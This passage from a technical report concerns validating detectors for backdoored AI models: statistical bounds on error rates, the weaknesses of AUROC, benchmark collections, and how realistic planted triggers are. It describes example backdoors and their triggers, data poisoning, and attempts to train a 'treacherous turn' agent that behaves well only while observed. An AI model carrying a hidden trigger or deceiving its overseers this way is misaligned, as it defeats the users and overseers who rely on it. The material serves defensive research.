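For a screen of inputs at run time, the tester needs the detection rate and false-alarm rate for each model, and how much these rates vary between models. Testing a thousand triggered prompts for one backdoor gives a precise result for that backdoor but almost no information about others. The clean prompts should include unfamiliar subjects and text that resembles the trigger.

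A screen that classifies whole models produces one result per model, however many inputs the tester runs. Results from models that share a starting checkpoint or a trigger are not fully independent, so each group of such models should go entirely into either the development set or the test set.

### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose that a screen catches ten backdoored models out of ten. If its true detection rate is p and the results are independent, the probability of this is $p^{10}$. Setting $p^{10}$ equal to 0.05 gives

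$$p=0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.74.$$

A screen with a detection rate below 74% would catch all ten backdoored models less than 5% of the time, so the result supports a rate above 74% with one-sided 95% confidence. A two-sided 95% interval would start at 69%. By the same reasoning, if the screen flags none of 20 clean models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/20}$, or about 14%.

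| Result | What it supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 backdoored models caught | Detection rate above 37% |
| 9 of 10 caught | Detection rate above 61% |
| 10 of 10 caught | Detection rate above 74% |
| 59 of 59 caught | Detection rate above 95% |
| No false alarms in 20 clean models | False-alarm rate below 14% |
| No false alarms in 299 | False-alarm rate below 1% |
| No false alarms in 2,995 | False-alarm rate below 0.1% |

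These bounds apply only to the mixture of attacks in the test. If the ten backdoored models include two examples of each of five attacks, detecting both examples of one attack supports only a detection rate above 22% for that attack. The rate for each attack matters because an attacker who knows about the screen will choose the attack it detects least often.

### When backdoors are rare

As with run-time inputs, a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. If a share π of models is backdoored, and the screen has a detection rate s and a false-alarm rate f, the share of flagged models that really are backdoored is

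$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose one model in 1,000 is backdoored, and the screen flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 95 of the 100 backdoored ones and 4,995 clean ones, so under 2% of the flagged models would be backdoored.

For half of the flagged models to be backdoored, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.095%. To demonstrate a rate that low, the tester would have to screen about 3,150 clean models without a false alarm, which is more models than any one TrojAI dataset contains.

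If a second screen had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, the share of backdoored models would rise to about 27% among those flagged by both. The share would be lower if both screens responded to the same peculiarity in a clean model. A different kind of follow-up check, such as searching for a trigger and confirming that it works, would be safer.

### When the screen tests many layers and classes

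A covariance test often produces a separate result for each layer and class, so a network with 32 layers and ten classes would have 320 results. If the results were independent and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a clean model would pass all of them with probability $0.99^{320}$, or 4%, and the screen would flag the other 96% of clean models.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5%, the test on each pair would need a false-alarm rate of 0.016%. A defender who sets thresholds by ranking the suspect among clean reference models would need 6,399 of them to reach that rate.

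Calibrating the whole screen at once requires far fewer reference models. The defender uses a separate group of clean models to put the 320 scores on a common scale, then keeps only the highest score for each model. The screen flags the suspect if its highest score exceeds those of all the reference models. As with a single score, 19 references are enough for a 5% false-alarm rate. This method also accounts for the correlation between neighbouring layers, which Bonferroni ignores. A researcher who tries many layers and reports only the best one needs to make the same correction.

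### What AUROC can hide

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that no defender would use. Two detectors can therefore both have an AUROC of 0.95 but perform very differently at a threshold that flags 1% of clean models. If the first detector scores 5% of clean models above every backdoored model and the rest below every backdoored model, it catches no backdoored models at that threshold. If the second scores 90% of backdoored models above every clean model, with the other 10% spread evenly among the clean ones, it catches about 90% of backdoored models.

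AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even if nobody knows where to put the threshold. TrojAI originally judged detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers and equals 0.69 for a detector that always gives a 50% probability of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues switched to AUROC because teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. This made rankings fairer, but AUROC doesn't show when a detector's probabilities are unreliable. On a set of malware classifiers, one weight-based detector had an AUROC of 0.72 but a cross-entropy of 0.97, so its probabilities were less useful than answering 50% every time.

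Small test sets are another problem. The four detectors that reached an AUROC of 1 in the language-model round were tested on only 12 models. If six were clean and six backdoored, guessing would rank them perfectly once in 924 attempts, so the detectors clearly did better than chance. But even if a detector raised no false alarms on six clean models, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% (the upper 95% confidence bound).

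A validation report should give the number of backdoored models the screen caught and the number of clean models it flagged at the fixed threshold, with confidence bounds. It should break these counts down by attack, architecture and type of clean model, because a good average can hide an attack that the screen always misses. It also helps to state what share of flagged models would be backdoored at a realistic base rate.

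### Public collections of backdoored models

The largest collection in this group, from TrojAI, has 19,264 models in 27 datasets, and about half of the models have backdoors. The totals below combine the datasets that Reese and colleagues list for each type of task.

| Task | Datasets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks with smaller models | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 |
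| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

Large language models make up only 1% of the collection, and the biggest has nine billion parameters. The programme has ended, but IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that ran it, still links to the datasets and a public leaderboard. Some rounds were still accepting submissions when the final report appeared in January 2026. The programme studied finished models, so its collection is not designed for testing screens of training data.

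A further 28,235 "leftover" models were left out of the official datasets. According to the Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* listing, some were extras and others missed the requirements for accuracy or attack success. After checking each one, a tester could use them to study weak backdoors.

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a separate competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. In the 2022 edition, entrants had to find backdoors designed to evade detection. There were four image-classification tasks, each with 250 training models, half of them backdoored. The organisers later released the validation and test models too, but only the training models had public labels when Huster, Lin and colleagues used the collection in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024).

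In the 2023 edition, entrants instead received a language model with hundreds of planted backdoors and had to find the triggers, according to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, by one of the winning teams. A related contest, described in *Competition Report* (2024), used five chat models, each with seven billion parameters and its own backdoor. Both contests tested whether entrants could recover triggers from models they knew were backdoored, so the results cannot be used to estimate false alarms.

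The original version of BackdoorBench, published in 2022, ran eight attacks against nine defences on image classifiers. Hughes and colleagues describe two language-model benchmarks, BackdoorLLM and the newer PoisonForge, as covering eight attack methods and three model families without varying the poisoning rate or evaluating defences. ToxScreen itself varies the rate between 1% and 10%, though most of its models use 10%. Its models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

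For its 2026 puzzle, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three much larger models, all versions of the 671-billion-parameter language model DeepSeek-V3. The firm apparently used 20,000 hours of processor time to do this, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* by zxsimon, an entrant. Entrants received the full weights, access to activations and a smaller warm-up model.

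*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, tushard, reports two of the official solutions. The warm-up model was meant to recite the golden ratio after the first 15 digits of pi, but it often did so when a prompt merely mentioned pi. The first large model calculated the next step of the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid, when it received a starting board. Jane Street also listed several false leads, including German text from the third model. Kruger (2026) reports solving all three large models in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, but Jane Street does not appear to have publicly confirmed this.

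The puzzle is a good test of whether a method works at a realistic scale, but it has too few models to establish an error rate. Even catching three out of three supports only the claim that the detection rate is above 37%. Testers should also check what actually sets off a backdoor instead of relying on the intended trigger, as the warm-up model shows.

### A simple classifier that did remarkably well

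Huster and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify backdoored models in many of these collections from their weights alone, without running the models or knowing anything about triggers. They trained it on models with known labels, separately for each architecture:

1. Subtract the weights of the common starting model, if there is one, and rescale each weight matrix to a standard deviation of 1.
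2. Keep the 25 matrices or vectors of weights that best separate clean from backdoored models.
3. From these, keep the 1,000 individual weights whose values separate the two groups best.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which adds up the 1,000 values with learned coefficients and converts the total to a probability.

The table shows results on hidden TrojAI test models. The competing methods were generally designed for a particular round, while the linear classifier used the same steps in every round.

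| TrojAI round | Task | AUROC | Cross-entropy | Best competing AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the training and test models had different triggers and came from different distributions, and the classifier did no better than guessing. In round 16, it ranked the models well, but its probabilities were no more useful than a constant 50%. It generally needed about 50 labelled models for each architecture, which a defender rarely has for a large language model.

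It is unclear whether the classifier detects backdoors or side effects of how the benchmark's creators made the models. Most TrojAI image and language models in these tests started from a shared public checkpoint. Reese and colleagues say this makes detection much easier, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly and a detector can examine the difference. In round 11, sorting the values in each weight matrix, which discards their positions, lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. The classifier was therefore relying partly on specific weights that changed in similar ways across models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint.

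Shared ancestry isn't the whole explanation. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, every model started from random weights. The unsorted classifier performed near chance on two of the four tasks, but sorting raised its AUROC to between 0.87 and 1.00 on all four. In another experiment, the sorted version had an AUROC between 0.83 and 1.00 when Huster and colleagues trained it on one trigger and tested it on another. This suggests that different backdoors leave a common trace. But the same team made all of those models, so the trace could come partly from that team's training procedure.

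Reese and colleagues found that many other TrojAI detectors reacted strongly to ordinary settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the training data. This is a concern because if the backdoored models in a benchmark needed longer training to reach the required attack success, for example, a detector could score well by measuring training time.

A tester can check whether a screen is picking up differences in training rather than backdoors by training two groups of clean models with different settings and seeing whether the screen separates them. A linear classifier is also a useful baseline. If it separates a benchmark's clean and backdoored models almost perfectly, the two groups may differ in many ways, so a covariance test's success on the same models is weak evidence that the test detects backdoors.

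### How realistic planted backdoors are

Benchmark creators usually plant strong backdoors, because weak ones make the labels uncertain. The five models in *Competition Report* were trained with a poisoning rate of 25%, but Souly and colleagues needed to poison only a tiny fraction of 1% of the training data. Results at 25% are a poor guide to how well a screen would detect an attack that poisons so little data.

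Planting a backdoor by fine-tuning can also damage the model in ways that a careful attacker would avoid. Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a companion post to ToxScreen, that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points compared with clean fine-tuning. Many unrelated words also made the models comply with harmful requests. A screen could flag such a model for this damage. Hughes and colleagues argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model would pass an ordinary audit, and they doubt that a company would deploy a model with these side effects.

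Narrow training leaves traces even when a model has no trigger. *Diff Mining* (2026) applied the output comparison described earlier to several "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw to study it. One had learned false facts about baking cakes, and the comparison clearly pointed to baking. Another had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers alone, yet "cat", "kitten" and "furry" were among the words that stood out. A backdoor hidden in a large and varied training run might leave much fainter traces.

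*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measuring how natural a deliberately backdoored model (a "model organism") is. In one test, a classifier tries to distinguish the model organism's written reasoning from the original model's, and the ideal accuracy is 50%, which is chance. In another, an AI judge checks whether words decoded from the activations reveal the purpose of the fine-tuning, and ideally none do. The paper assumes that a realistic model organism should have much the same activations as the original model.

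That assumption is a problem for a covariance test, which looks for differences in activations. Discarding every model with an obvious trace may remove the evidence the test uses, but keeping such models may let it succeed because of artefacts. Testers can't settle this directly without examples of real attacks, so they should report detection separately for models with high and low naturalness scores.

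Harder tests have already changed some conclusions. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a trigger from knowledge of the harmful behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Realistic attackers may also have more resources than a research team. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* considers attacks by a foreign power, an employee of an AI company and a misaligned AI system.

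Some backdoors might not need any training examples that contain the trigger. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a paper about a model trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film. It had apparently inferred both the trigger and the behaviour from what it already knew. A screen that looks for a poisoned minority in the training data would have nothing to find, and validating it on the standard image attacks would not reveal this failure.

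It is less certain whether ordinary training produces hidden behaviour of this kind. The TrojAI evaluators tried to create a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well only while it is observed. They rewarded the agent for such a turn in simple simulated environments, but it never emerged. They could easily produce similar behaviour with poisoned data. Testers can therefore build examples of it, but these may not have the same internal structure as behaviour that arose naturally.

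Models labeled "clean" because nobody tampered with them still learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans" because an attacker may be able to exploit them like planted triggers. If a screen flags such a model, the validation report should list the alarm separately from other false alarms, because the model may still be unsafe to use.
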